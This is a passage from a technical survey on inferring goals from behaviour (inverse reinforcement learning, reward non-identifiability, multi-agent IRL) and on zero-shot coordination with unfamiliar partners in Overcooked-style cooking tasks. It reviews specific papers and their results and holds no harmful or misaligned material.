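This ambiguity stops being harmless when the robot can do something that she could not. If the robot can adjust the toaster, it would do best never to burn the bread under one of the two rewards, and always to burn it under the other. Even a slight adjustment can matter, because redistribution can involve numbers of any size. Rewards of 1,001 for good toast and −999 for burnt toast also average 1 when the toaster burns 50 per cent of slices, but the average rises to 21 when it burns 49 per cent. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may lead the robot to do the opposite of what the person wants. The same is true of any change in γ, except in an environment where actions make no difference.

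### Watching the same person in several tasks

An observer can rule out many of these rewards by watching the person do different tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide a person's reward into a part that she brings to every task and a part specific to the task. For example, a driver who is parking wants to get into the space, but she also wants to be considerate to other drivers, as she does on every trip. A car given only the parking goal might box in its neighbours. Amin and colleagues assume that the task-specific part is known, and ask how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn the rest.

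If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs only a few demonstrations. It sets up a task in which the person, wherever she starts, can either stay put for a known bonus or penalty or move to a reference state worth zero. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, that state must be worth at least 0.5 to her. The agent then adjusts the bonus or penalty and asks for another demonstration, and each one halves the range of possible values. If values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01. The number of states doesn't matter, because each demonstration tests all of them at once.

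An assistant in a real home can't choose its tasks. In this version, the agent proposes a policy for each new task, and the person corrects it only if it falls short of the best policy by more than some tolerance ε. The agent keeps track of the region of rewards that are still possible and acts as though the one in the centre were correct. Each correction rules out all the rewards on one side of that centre. Amin and colleagues prove that the person will make at most 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε) corrections, where d is the number of unknown values in her reward. With ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065. This is an upper limit for the worst possible sequence of tasks, but they also show that the worst case grows at least in proportion to d under any method.

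The agent may stop making mistakes long before it has identified the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can do it correctly by copying the first demonstration, so it never learns anything else.

These guarantees depend on the person acting optimally in every task and having the same preferences in each. If she parks badly because she lacks skill, the agent will infer that she prefers to park that way.

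### Separating what someone wants from how well she plans

A person who walks towards A may want to be at A, or she may want to be as far from A as possible but reliably choose the wrong actions. The second explanation is implausible, but her actions alone can't rule it out. In the noisily rational model, the probability of each action depends on β and Q only through their product, β · Q, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. In the A/B grid, a woman who wants to reach A and a woman who wants to avoid it but reliably chooses wrongly would both step left 47 per cent of the time.

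The sign of β matters even if the observer considers only the two original goals. With β = −1, a step left gives A a probability of 12 per cent instead of 88.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into a policy, including all her biases and blind spots. The observer can see at most the policy. All of the following pairs produce exactly the same one:

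| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Roughly rational, with ordinary human biases | What she actually wants |
| The same planner in reverse | The opposite of what she wants |
| Takes whichever action pays most at once | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes whichever action pays least at once | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

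Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation does not help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that fit the person together generate her policy, so they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the last three pairs in the table adds only a few instructions to the policy, so it is very close to the minimum complexity. The reversed pair is the correct pair with two minus signs added. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what she wants from its opposite, and it may well favour an explanation in which she wants nothing.

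Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a preference for simplicity favours the empty explanations over the true one, because a true account of someone's planning would have to describe her biases in great detail. In one experiment they cite, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference, whereas a planner that ignores the reward would not. The whole argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

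Watching the person in more tasks does not help, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in those tasks too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay that discusses the paper, notes that when two theories make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. It adds that this does not matter for prediction, because either theory will do. But it matters a great deal for a robot meant to help, because the right action under one explanation is the opposite of the right action under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the robot makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

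Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually do roughly what is good for them.

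In Bayesian terms, such an assumption is a prior over planners, and it need not be exact. If the observer in the grid thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that β is −1 and a 99 per cent chance that it is 1, then after a step left the observer gives A a probability of 87 per cent, almost the same as before. An observer who considers the two values equally likely gives A only 40 per cent after the same step.

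A short list of goals helps in a different way. Suppose the list contains A and B but not "keep away from A". This rules out a woman who wants to keep away from A but always does the wrong thing, whose steps would look the same as those of a woman who sensibly wants A. The observer can then learn from further steps. A woman who wants B and always does the wrong thing would mostly go left, while a woman who sensibly wants A would go left or up equally often. If the first step is left and the second is up, the second step is more than four times as likely from the woman who sensibly wants A. But the observer has to choose the list, and that choice is itself a normative assumption.

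### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

The observer has to assume something about how people plan, and no assumption will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate find that a small mistake in this assumption leads to only a small mistake about the reward in some cases but not in others.

In their set-up, the person acts on her true reward in one way, while the observer assumes that she acts on it in another. The observer then finds a reward that would explain her policy if that assumption were correct. Skalse and Abate define a distance between this inferred reward and the true one that ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the rewards are almost unrelated. A small distance guarantees that the person loses little if the robot acts on the inferred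 reward instead of the true one.

The table gives their results for an observer who uses the noisily rational model and has unlimited data.

| What the observer gets wrong | What it can still rely on |
|---|---|
| The size of β, if β is positive | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of errors, if the best actions are still the most frequent | The best policies, but not the rest of the ranking |
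| The discount factor γ, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| How actions change the world, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The recorded policy, by any amount | No distance below 1 |

The first row shows that inverse planning still ranks rewards correctly when the observer has the wrong β. If the observer thinks β is 1 and it is really 0.5, the inferred rewards are half as large as they should be. The wrong β can still make an observer overconfident after a few steps, as it did in the grid, but it does not reverse the conclusion. By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that a model that assumes people are perfectly rational does not tolerate any error.

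The trouble with γ comes from potential shaping. Suppose the woman's feelings about plates were 1,000 times stronger, so that picking one up gives a reward of 4,500, holding it gives −500 a step and putting it down gives −5,000. With discounting at γ = 0.9, these rewards still cancel out, so she still lays the table. But a robot that has learned this reward and plans with γ = 0.91 will calculate a loss of 95.5 from picking up a plate, holding it for a step and putting it down. If a laid table is worth only 10, the robot will leave the plates where they are.

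Real observers are bound to be wrong about γ. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people do not discount by a constant factor. People are more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay starting next year. Observers are also often wrong about what a person expects her actions to do, because people have false beliefs, such as the woman's belief that the dirty plates are clean.

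The theorems describe the worst case, though. A sensible observer would start with a prior that favours moderate rewards, which would have excluded the woman with extreme feelings about plates. Similarly, the proof of the last row in the table relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, so that a tiny change in behaviour corresponds to a complete change of preference. Skalse and Abate suggest leaving such people out. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So a better model of human planning is worth having, even though no theorem guarantees how much it will help. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such a model from data in 2019 but, by Skalse and Abate's account, ran into serious practical difficulties.

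### What an equilibrium leaves open

When several agents act together, each one's behaviour depends on what the others do, and an observer may only ever see one combination of behaviours. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) find that an observer can learn very little about agents' rewards from seeing one equilibrium.

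Freihaut and Ramponi use a version of the Stag Hunt as their example. Each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they do different things. An observer who repeatedly sees both hunt stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. This gives one inequality for each hunter, w ≥ x in the table below. The observer has never seen what a hunter does when the other hunts hare, so the payoffs y and z could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give the second and third games as fitting the same observations.

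| One hunter's payoffs | Both hunt stag (w) | She hunts hare, he hunts stag (x) | She hunts stag, he hunts hare (y) | Both hunt hare (z) | Her best reply if he hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Hare |
| Stag is always better | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Stag |
| Two hare hunters are a disaster | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 | Stag |

A robot that took the woman's place would do well with any of these rewards as long as the man kept hunting stag. If he switched to hare, a robot that had settled on the second or third game would hunt the stag by itself and get nothing.

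The number of unobserved payoffs grows quickly. With three agents and four actions each, one agent's reward has 64 entries for every state. An observer who sees a single fixed combination of actions gets three inequalities, which involve only four of those entries.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring that the inferred rewards preserve every equilibrium of the real game, including the ones that nobody played. That would exclude both impostors, but the observer would have to know all of the equilibria, and even computing one is intractable in general. They turn instead to entropy regularisation, which gives each player a small extra reward for being unpredictable. Each player then chooses every action some of the time:

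P(action) ∝ exp(average payoff of the action / λ)

The average is over the other player's actions, and λ sets how much each player values being unpredictable. For a single decision, this is the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ, applied to both players at once.

The players now sometimes hunt hare, so the observer gets some evidence about every payoff. Freihaut and Ramponi also say that regularisation leaves the game with only one equilibrium, so there is no need to explain why the players chose it over another. In this game, that is true only if λ is large enough. When λ is 0.2 for both players, there are still three equilibria, in which each player hunts stag about 1 per cent, 17 per cent or nearly 100 per cent of the time.

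Suppose λ is 2 for the woman and 1 for the man. (The paper prints 0.5 for the first player, but its probabilities require 2.) She then hunts stag 78 per cent of the time and he does so 89 per cent of the time. If the observer knows both values of λ, it can work backwards from these frequencies to the average advantage of stag over hare for each player:

0.89(w − x) + 0.11(y − z) = 2.53

0.78(w − x) + 0.22(y − z) = 2.09

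The solution gives w − x of about 3 and y − z of about −1, which match the actual game but neither impostor.

To solve the equations, the observer had to assume that both hunters have the same payoffs. Without that assumption, each hunter's equation has its own two unknowns. For example, the woman's equation still holds if w − x is 2.72 and y − z is 1, and stag is again always better for her. Instead of assuming equal payoffs, the observer could watch her hunt with someone who goes after hares more often. That would give a second equation for the same two unknowns, if she knows her new partner's habits and adjusts to them.

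Even then, the observer learns only differences. If we add 10 to both y and z, her behaviour does not change, because she cannot choose what the man does. But she would now get 11 if both hunted hare and 3 if both hunted stag, so she would much rather he hunted hare. Her choices in such a game show how she ranks her own options given what he does, but not which option she would like him to take, which a robot in his position would need to know to help her.

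Freihaut and Ramponi show that further structure can remove most of the remaining doubt. If the game is zero-sum and each payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action, the observer can find the rewards up to a constant. They also bound how much data the method needs when the observer has to estimate the policies. The bound grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions and with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action. Halving that probability makes the bound 16 times larger, so skilled players who hardly ever try the worse option are the hardest to learn about.

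### When the other agent is an unfamiliar AI

Most of these replies rely on the observer knowing something about people. An observer can write a short list of goals for someone in a kitchen because it knows what people do in kitchens. For the same reason, it can assume that β is positive and that nobody has strong feelings about plates. If the other agent is a program from an unknown maker, the observer has much less reason to trust the list or the prior. A cleaning robot that keeps moving plates may be rewarded for the number of plates it moves, a goal few people would think to put on the list.

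The discount factor, γ, is a particular problem because an observer who has to guess it loses any guarantee about the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate note that programmers tend to choose γ for trained agents somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which value they used. The maker could publish γ and the agent's training task, but an observer who meets the agent in a corridor may have neither.

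A program is in some ways easier than a person to observe across several tasks, because a tester can run it through hundreds without tiring it. But the results identify its reward only if it plans well and keeps the same preferences throughout, and the tester has no general knowledge of programs to support either assumption. An agent may also behave ambiguously on purpose. The calculation for the two hunters has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each responds to the other in the noisily rational way, and a program may follow a fixed routine whatever its partner does.

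An observer can still look for a response that suits every goal that fits the evidence, without deciding which one is correct. If a delivery robot is coming down a corridor, for example, stepping aside is sensible whether the robot is heading for the lift or the kitchen, but opening a locked door for it is sensible only under some of its possible goals. An unfamiliar program's actions fit more goals, so fewer responses will suit them all.

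## Cooperating with a partner never met before

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without prior agreement or further training. For example, two cooks making soup together know each other's goal, but they may not know how the other likes to work, including who fetches the onions, who fetches the dishes, and which way they walk around the counter. An agent can coordinate by inferring during play what sort of partner it has, or by learning habits beforehand that suit almost any partner. Either approach can earn a high score, so the score alone does not show that the agent inferred anything.

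### How self-play produces private conventions

Most experiments on this problem use a simplified version of *Overcooked*, the video game that Wang and colleagues also adapted. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, pour the finished soup into a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. In some of the standard kitchens, the cooks walk around a central counter in a corridor one square wide, so they cannot pass each other.

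The simplest way to train a cook is self-play, which pairs it with a copy of itself. If S(π, ρ) is the average score when a cook with policy π works with a cook with policy ρ, self-play tries to maximize S(π, π). In a ring-shaped kitchen, "always walk clockwise" and "always walk anticlockwise" both score very well by this measure, but a cook following one blocks a cook following the other. If training is equally likely to settle on either policy, two independently trained cooks will clash half the time.

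Real training runs do diverge like this. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined which way their self-play cooks moved when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen. Some preferred to go up, starting a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, starting an anticlockwise one.

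Agents can perform much worse with partners they have never met. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put four agents in the centre of a small grid with four destinations and rewarded them for each reaching a different one. The destinations can be divided among the agents in 24 equally good ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Every agent could see where the others were heading, but self-play had given it no reason to use that information.

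### Human models and varied populations

One remedy is to train an agent with a partner that plays like a person. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing *Overcooked* together, trained a network to imitate them, and used this human proxy as the training partner for a new agent. The new agent worked better with human proxies than self-play agents did, and it had a smaller advantage with real people.

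This approach needs human data for every kitchen, and little is available. The recordings Zhang and colleagues use from that project contain 12 to 19 games per kitchen.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called Fictitious Co-Play. It first trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves a frozen copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these copies. The different starting points supply different conventions, and the early copies stand in for people who play poorly. In tests with people, the resulting agents scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained with a human proxy, and people preferred them.

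Fictitious Co-Play replaces S(π, π) in the formula with the average of S(π, ρ) over many partners ρ. Suppose two cooks score 10 if they walk the same way round the ring and 0 otherwise, and half the partners walk each way. A cook who always walks clockwise now averages only 5. A cook who waits to see which way the partner walks, then follows, might score 9 with everyone. But a cook who stays on one side and passes onions across the counter might score 7 with everyone, without watching the partner. Training favours the higher score, so if waiting took long enough to bring the second cook's score below 7, training would produce the cook who passes onions without watching.

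Training with a population of partners also prepares an agent only for the conventions those partners use. In the task with four destinations, Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score from 77 to 236, still far below the 987 its agents scored with copies of themselves. If eight training partners each settle on one of the 24 ways to share out the destinations, the population lacks at least 16 of them. Kang and colleagues penalised training partners for entering certain states, chosen afresh each time, which forced them to find other ways of doing the task. An agent trained with these partners scored 957 in cross-play.

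### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

A household robot will have to work in new kitchens as well as with new people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play in many different kitchens produces an agent that also works better with people, but performance was poor when they varied the partners at the same time. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in varying both kitchens and partners with a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play.

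Training has two stages. In the first, eight agents each learn by self-play in kitchens that a program generates, with the onions, pots and delivery counter in different places. Six of them, saved early, midway and late in training, become the partners, and the other two are kept for testing. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these frozen partners, again in constantly changing kitchens.

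The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. A recurrent network compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, zₜ. The agent chooses its action aₜ from zₜ, and a separate part of the network uses zₜ and aₜ to predict the next state. The penalty for a poor prediction is

L = −log P(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The next state depends on the agent's action, the partner's action and the rules of the kitchen. The network receives the agent's action as an input, and the rules are the same in every game. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the partner, so training pushes the network to store in zₜ whatever helps predict the partner's action.

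At the corner, half the partners go up and half go right. A network that cannot tell them apart gives each move a probability of one half and has an average penalty of 0.69. If the partner's earlier moves let it be 95 per cent sure, and it is right that often, the average penalty falls to 0.20. But the penalty depends only on the predictions, so shallow clues that improve them count as much as deep ones. For example, someone walking left will probably take another step left, and a network can use that regularity without representing why she is walking.

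Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on a simple task in which two agents must meet at one of two places. An agent trained by self-play in varied environments got about half the reward of one trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play when tested with new partners and new places. Varying the environment therefore did not stop the self-play agents from forming conventions.

In *Overcooked*, 73 people recruited online played with agents trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play and by five other methods: Fictitious Co-Play, two methods that deliberately make the partner population more varied, one that rewards the agent for identifying its partner, and cross-environment cooperation, the 2025 self-play method. Each person was assigned one of two ring-shaped kitchens and played one 200-step game with each kind of agent, in random order. Pairs with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent had a significantly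 higher average score than pairs with any of the others. People also rated that agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

Four of the five rivals had trained in the kitchen where they were tested, while the winner had never seen it. The most informative comparison is with the fifth, cross-environment cooperation, because it also trained in varied kitchens and had not seen the test kitchens. Unlike that method, the winner had varied partners and predicted the next state. In a separate test with AI partners, removing the prediction clearly lowered the score.

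The winning agent's training partners were not especially diverse. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population behaved in the same situation. Their own population averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.34 and 0.43 for the two methods designed to increase variety. More diverse partners therefore cannot explain the agent's lead over those methods.

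They also looked for signs that the agent represents its partner. A simple classifier that reads zₜ predicted better than chance whether an AI partner came from early, middle or late in training, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The same classifier found no useful information in the internal state of the cross-environment cooperation agent. In games with people, the zₜ classifier's labels loosely matched the players' own reports. Those it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience of *Overcooked*.

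The agent also adapted its behaviour to its partner. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, a nearby pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearby pot, since the partner is likely to bring the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to go to the other pot and complete a soup itself. Across all five standard kitchens, the agent's choice of action in a given state depended on the partner's skill more than chance would explain.

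This is good evidence that the agent adapts, but weaker evidence that an estimate of skill causes it to adapt. The classifier shows that zₜ contains information about skill, but zₜ may also contain information correlated with skill, such as how long the pair took to reach that point. Testing whether the skill estimate causes the adaptation would require changing that estimate inside the network and seeing whether the action changes.

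### Identifying the partner during play

A designer can give an agent explicit hypotheses about its partner instead of leaving a network to develop its own model. Albrecht and Stone describe a family of methods in which these hypotheses are called types. A type specifies the probability that the partner will take each action after any history. The agent starts with a prior over a set of types and updates it with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, except that it compares ways of behaving instead of goals.

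The agent does not have to learn a new partner's behaviour from scratch, so it can often identify the partner's type after a few actions. The types may come from an expert, earlier partners or recorded games, and a type can itself be a program that learns.

A partner who fits none of the listed types causes the same problem as a goal missing from an observer's list. The harm depends on how closely the nearest type resembles the partner. Albrecht and Stone report experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which agents chasing a target together did well even when the list lacked their partners' true types, as long as it included similar ones. They also describe a method by Rovatsos and colleagues that adds a new type when a partner does not match any existing one.

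#### Learned strategies

An agent that identifies its partner's type needs a set of types to choose from. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) extract the types from recordings of AI agents playing a harder version of *Overcooked*. A network compresses 50 steps of an agent's play into eight numbers, from which it can predict the agent's next 50 actions. Agents that play alike end up with similar numbers, and a clustering program divides them into types, of which it found 11 in one kitchen. The cooperating agent then trains with partners generated from each cluster and is given the partner's cluster during training.

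With a new partner, it has to estimate the cluster from the partner's actions. Each of the K clusters has a weight, w, and after every action *a* the agent makes two changes:

w ← w · P(a | cluster)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w ← (1 − α) · w + α / K

With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2, which weakens the evidence from each action, and α to 0.4, which returns some weight to every cluster at each step. With 11 clusters, no weight can fall below about 4 per cent or rise above 64 per cent.

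The second change lets the agent adapt to a partner who switches strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, and each of the partner's actions is eight times as likely under one as under the other. After 100 such actions, an agent using Bayes' rule would need more than 100 equally strong actions of the opposite kind before it favored the other cluster. An agent with the second change and the settings above needs only two, but this means that two odd moves in a row by a consistent partner will also make it switch. When Li and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a game, their agent adjusted, while a version without the second change did not and earned less afterwards.

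Li and colleagues say that an agent facing a completely new strategy will do no worse than its best response to the closest strategy it knows. Their mathematical guarantee is narrower, because it limits only the error in predicting the partner's actions. A partner can be easy to predict from the nearest cluster and still need a different response. They also acknowledge that the agent can generalise only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

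The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar AI partners. GAMMA also trains with partners that a network generates, but does not divide them into types. The last column is for an agent trained directly with the original population.

| Kitchen | Learned strategies | GAMMA | Original population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
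| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the ring, knowing the partner's type gave hardly any advantage over the simplest method. In Forced Coordination, where a barrier separates the cooks and each has a fixed part of the job, it gave worse results than that method. Li and colleagues think this is because many of the generated partners are incompetent. If the other cook never does her part, no soup gets made, and the agent learns little from the game.

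In a test with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute games, one with each kind of agent. Teams with the learned-strategy agent scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Participants also found the learned-strategy agent more fluent and trustworthy than the agent trained with the original population.

#### Partners as programs

A cluster in a list of eight numbers is hard for a person to read or correct. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead describe the other agent with a short computer program. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without inferring what the person wants.

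This method shows a language model what the other agent has done so far and asks it to write many short Python programs that would produce the same actions. Each program specifies one action for every situation. Since people do not follow scripts perfectly, the method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, the specified action gets 90 per cent and each of the others 2 per cent, so one wrong prediction cuts a program's odds by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with a prior that favours short programs, then predicts the next action by a vote among the most probable programs.

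When a program fits badly, the method can discard it and ask the language model for a new one, so the list of hypotheses is not fixed in advance. Replacing programs helped when the method started with few of them but made little difference when it started with many. If the language model never writes a program like the partner's, the method treats the mismatch as random mistakes by the partner, which ε accounts for.

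Jha and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where agents patrol or move coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten scripts, and the method predicted their next actions better than the three alternatives, which included inverse planning with a language model. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 25 people who made the same kind of predictions. People predicted actions much better on some tasks, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which has a clear goal and requires actions that depend on where the blocks are. The method was more accurate than people on repetitive tasks, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down.

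The test favoured scripts, since the participants had been asked to follow one. It also measured only prediction. Nobody had to cooperate with an agent that used the programs, and an agent that predicts its partner well may still respond poorly.

### When the partner is out of sight

In the experiments so far, the agent could usually see the whole kitchen. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limited each cook's view to a square area around itself, typically seven tiles by seven, so partners often disappeared from view. The agent predicts where the partner is and will be over the next 20 steps, which actions the partner will take soon, and which it tends to take later. The agent does not infer the partner's goal, so the title uses "intention" loosely.

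A separate network makes these predictions from the agent's own observations and passes a summary to the network that chooses actions. During training, the simulator supplies the partner's true position and later actions as the correct answers. Yang and colleagues also improved the generated training partners by letting their system use what both cooks saw while it learned to generate them. This helped it tell apart partners that look the same from one cook's limited view.

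Playing with 12 unfamiliar AI partners in a burrito kitchen, the full system scored 249 in the open layout, while the best of six other methods scored 166. In the ring layout, it scored 126 and the best other method scored 77. In Forced Coordination, the difference was too small to be meaningful. When 66 people played one two-minute game with each of three agents, they averaged 476 with the full system and 356 and 370 with the other two, and 48 of them liked the full system best.

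These comparisons do not show whether the prediction caused the gain, because the training partners had changed as well. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the parts separately in the open layout:

| Version | Score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| GAMMA, used as the baseline | 163 ± 11 |
| Better training partners | 182 ± 9 |
| Better partners and predicted actions | 211 ± 9 |
| Better partners and predicted location | 213 ± 5 |
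| Both predictions, without better partners | 183 ± 12 |
| Better partners and both predictions | 249 ± 12 |

The two predictions added 67 points when the agent trained with the better partners. Without those partners, they added only 20, which could be due to chance. The predictions therefore seem to have helped mainly when the agent had practised with partners that were useful to distinguish between.

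Making an agent predict its partner is not enough on its own. When Yang and colleagues added prediction tasks to the baseline's network, the score fell from 163 to 89. Enlarging that network to match the full system's size did not help either. The added prediction tasks differed slightly from those in the full system, but the result suggests that how the agent uses its predictions matters.

The most direct test blanked out the summary that the trained agent received from the prediction network, without changing the agent itself. The agent's choices changed little while the partner was in view and more once the partner had disappeared. Its score fell, most sharply with the partners who were out of sight most often. The evidence on partner skill lacked this kind of intervention. However, the agent had learned to rely on a summary, so a blank one may have disrupted it in other ways. Replacing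 the summary with one from a game with a different partner would have been a cleaner test.

Another result makes it doubtful that finding hidden partners explains most of the lead. When Yang and colleagues retrained the systems with a full view of the kitchen, the lead grew, with 256 for their system and 143 for GAMMA. It should have shrunk if it came from guessing where the partner was. The test partners still had a limited view, so they may have behaved in ways that agents trained with a full view had never met. Yang and colleagues suspect this is the main reason another rival, GOAT, fell from 166 to 103. The open layout also hides partners less than the others do.

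### Inference or robust habits

A robot that always steps aside in a corridor will get along with most people without inferring anything about them. Some of the success in these experiments probably didn't depend on inference either. Cross-environment cooperation trains an agent only with itself, yet the agent worked better with people than earlier self-play agents did. Zhang and colleagues could not read a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. Training in varied kitchens may just have made rigid routines useless. Similarly, in the study by Wang and colleagues, cooks with a sensible first guess about the division of work did almost as well if they never updated it.

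Li and colleagues trained versions of their agent with different numbers of clusters, which gives a rough idea of how much identification can add. With one cluster there is nothing to identify, and the agent still scored 651. With 11 it scored 866, about a third more. More clusters did not always help, since the agent scored 620 with four and 649 with 16. Changing the number of clusters also changes how the agent samples its training partners, so some of the gain may have come from that instead.

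Habit cannot explain everything these agents do, however. An agent with a fixed habit would not act differently in the same situation with a skilled and an unskilled partner, or recover when someone replaces its partner in the middle of a game. These agents do respond to their partners, but they have been shown to respond only to skill, recent style of play and likely next moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's internal state captures a broad level of skill, not what a particular partner intends to do.

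Yang and colleagues point out that the five kitchens in the standard version of *Overcooked* supply only onions and allow only one recipe, so the partner's goal is never in doubt. For one of their own tests, they chose a kitchen that also has tomatoes and allows three soups, so a cook has to work out which one the partner is making. Their system scored 402 there, and the two alternatives scored 350 and 326. They did not measure how often it identified the right soup.

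A better test would change the kitchen after the agent has watched its partner. Suppose the partner has been going left to fetch tomatoes, and the tomatoes then move to the right. An agent that has inferred which soup she is making will expect her to go right, while one that has learned her habits will expect her to go left. Jha and colleagues come closest to this test. They watched scripted agents in one environment, then used the same programs to predict their behaviour in another. The predictions were less accurate than in the first environment but still better than those of the alternatives. But a script such as "patrol anticlockwise" can carry over to a new place without anyone knowing what the patrol is for, so even this result does not require inferring a goal.

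### Human proxies, short games and few kitchens

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers do much of their evaluation with human proxies. The proxies that Zhang and colleagues use for testing are small networks trained on three to five recorded games per kitchen. They have no memory, so they cannot get used to a partner during a game as a person can. Good results with them show that an agent can handle typical human moves, but not that it can handle a person who is adapting to it.

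Li et al. and Yang et al. use another kind of stand-in, AI agents with artificial preferences. One agent might gain 20 points for washing a plate, while another might lose 30. This makes the partners clearly different, and the researchers know exactly how they differ. But people may not differ in these ways. Someone who leaves the plates may dislike washing up, may not have noticed that they are dirty, or may think washing them is the other cook's job.

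The length of the game affects which method looks best. An agent that spends its first 50 steps identifying its partner has used a quarter of a 200-step game, but only 2 per cent of the 2,400-step games that Li and colleagues use. They chose longer games partly to leave time for adaptation. Even in those games, an agent rewarded for identifying its partner scored 313, slightly below the 344 of an agent trained directly with the population. Li and colleagues think the first agent's method was designed to learn over several games and could not infer enough about the partner within one. In all three studies with people, each person played only one game with each agent, so none of them shows how cooperation changes as a person and an agent become familiar with each other over repeated games.

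Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use *Overcooked*, almost all of which train and test in the same kitchens. Their results show that this can be misleading, because every method trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 newly generated ones, including methods that did well in the standard kitchens. But the new kitchens came from the same kind of generator as the training kitchens, and they differ in layout, not in what the cooks have to do. The people in the study played in only two kitchens, both ring-shaped, where success depends heavily on agreeing which way to walk.

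## When the other side is also inferring

In most of the methods so far, one agent observes another, but in a shared kitchen each observes the other. The robot's best action depends on what the woman will do, which depends on what she expects the robot to do, which depends on what she thinks the robot expects of her. This chain has no natural end, so an agent that tried to follow all of it would never act. Researchers cut it short either by assuming that people reason only a step or two ahead, or by fixing how many layers of belief an agent tracks.

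### Reasoning in levels

Level-k reasoning, a model from economics, starts with a level-0 agent, who does not think about the others. A level-1 agent assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to them. A level-2 agent assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

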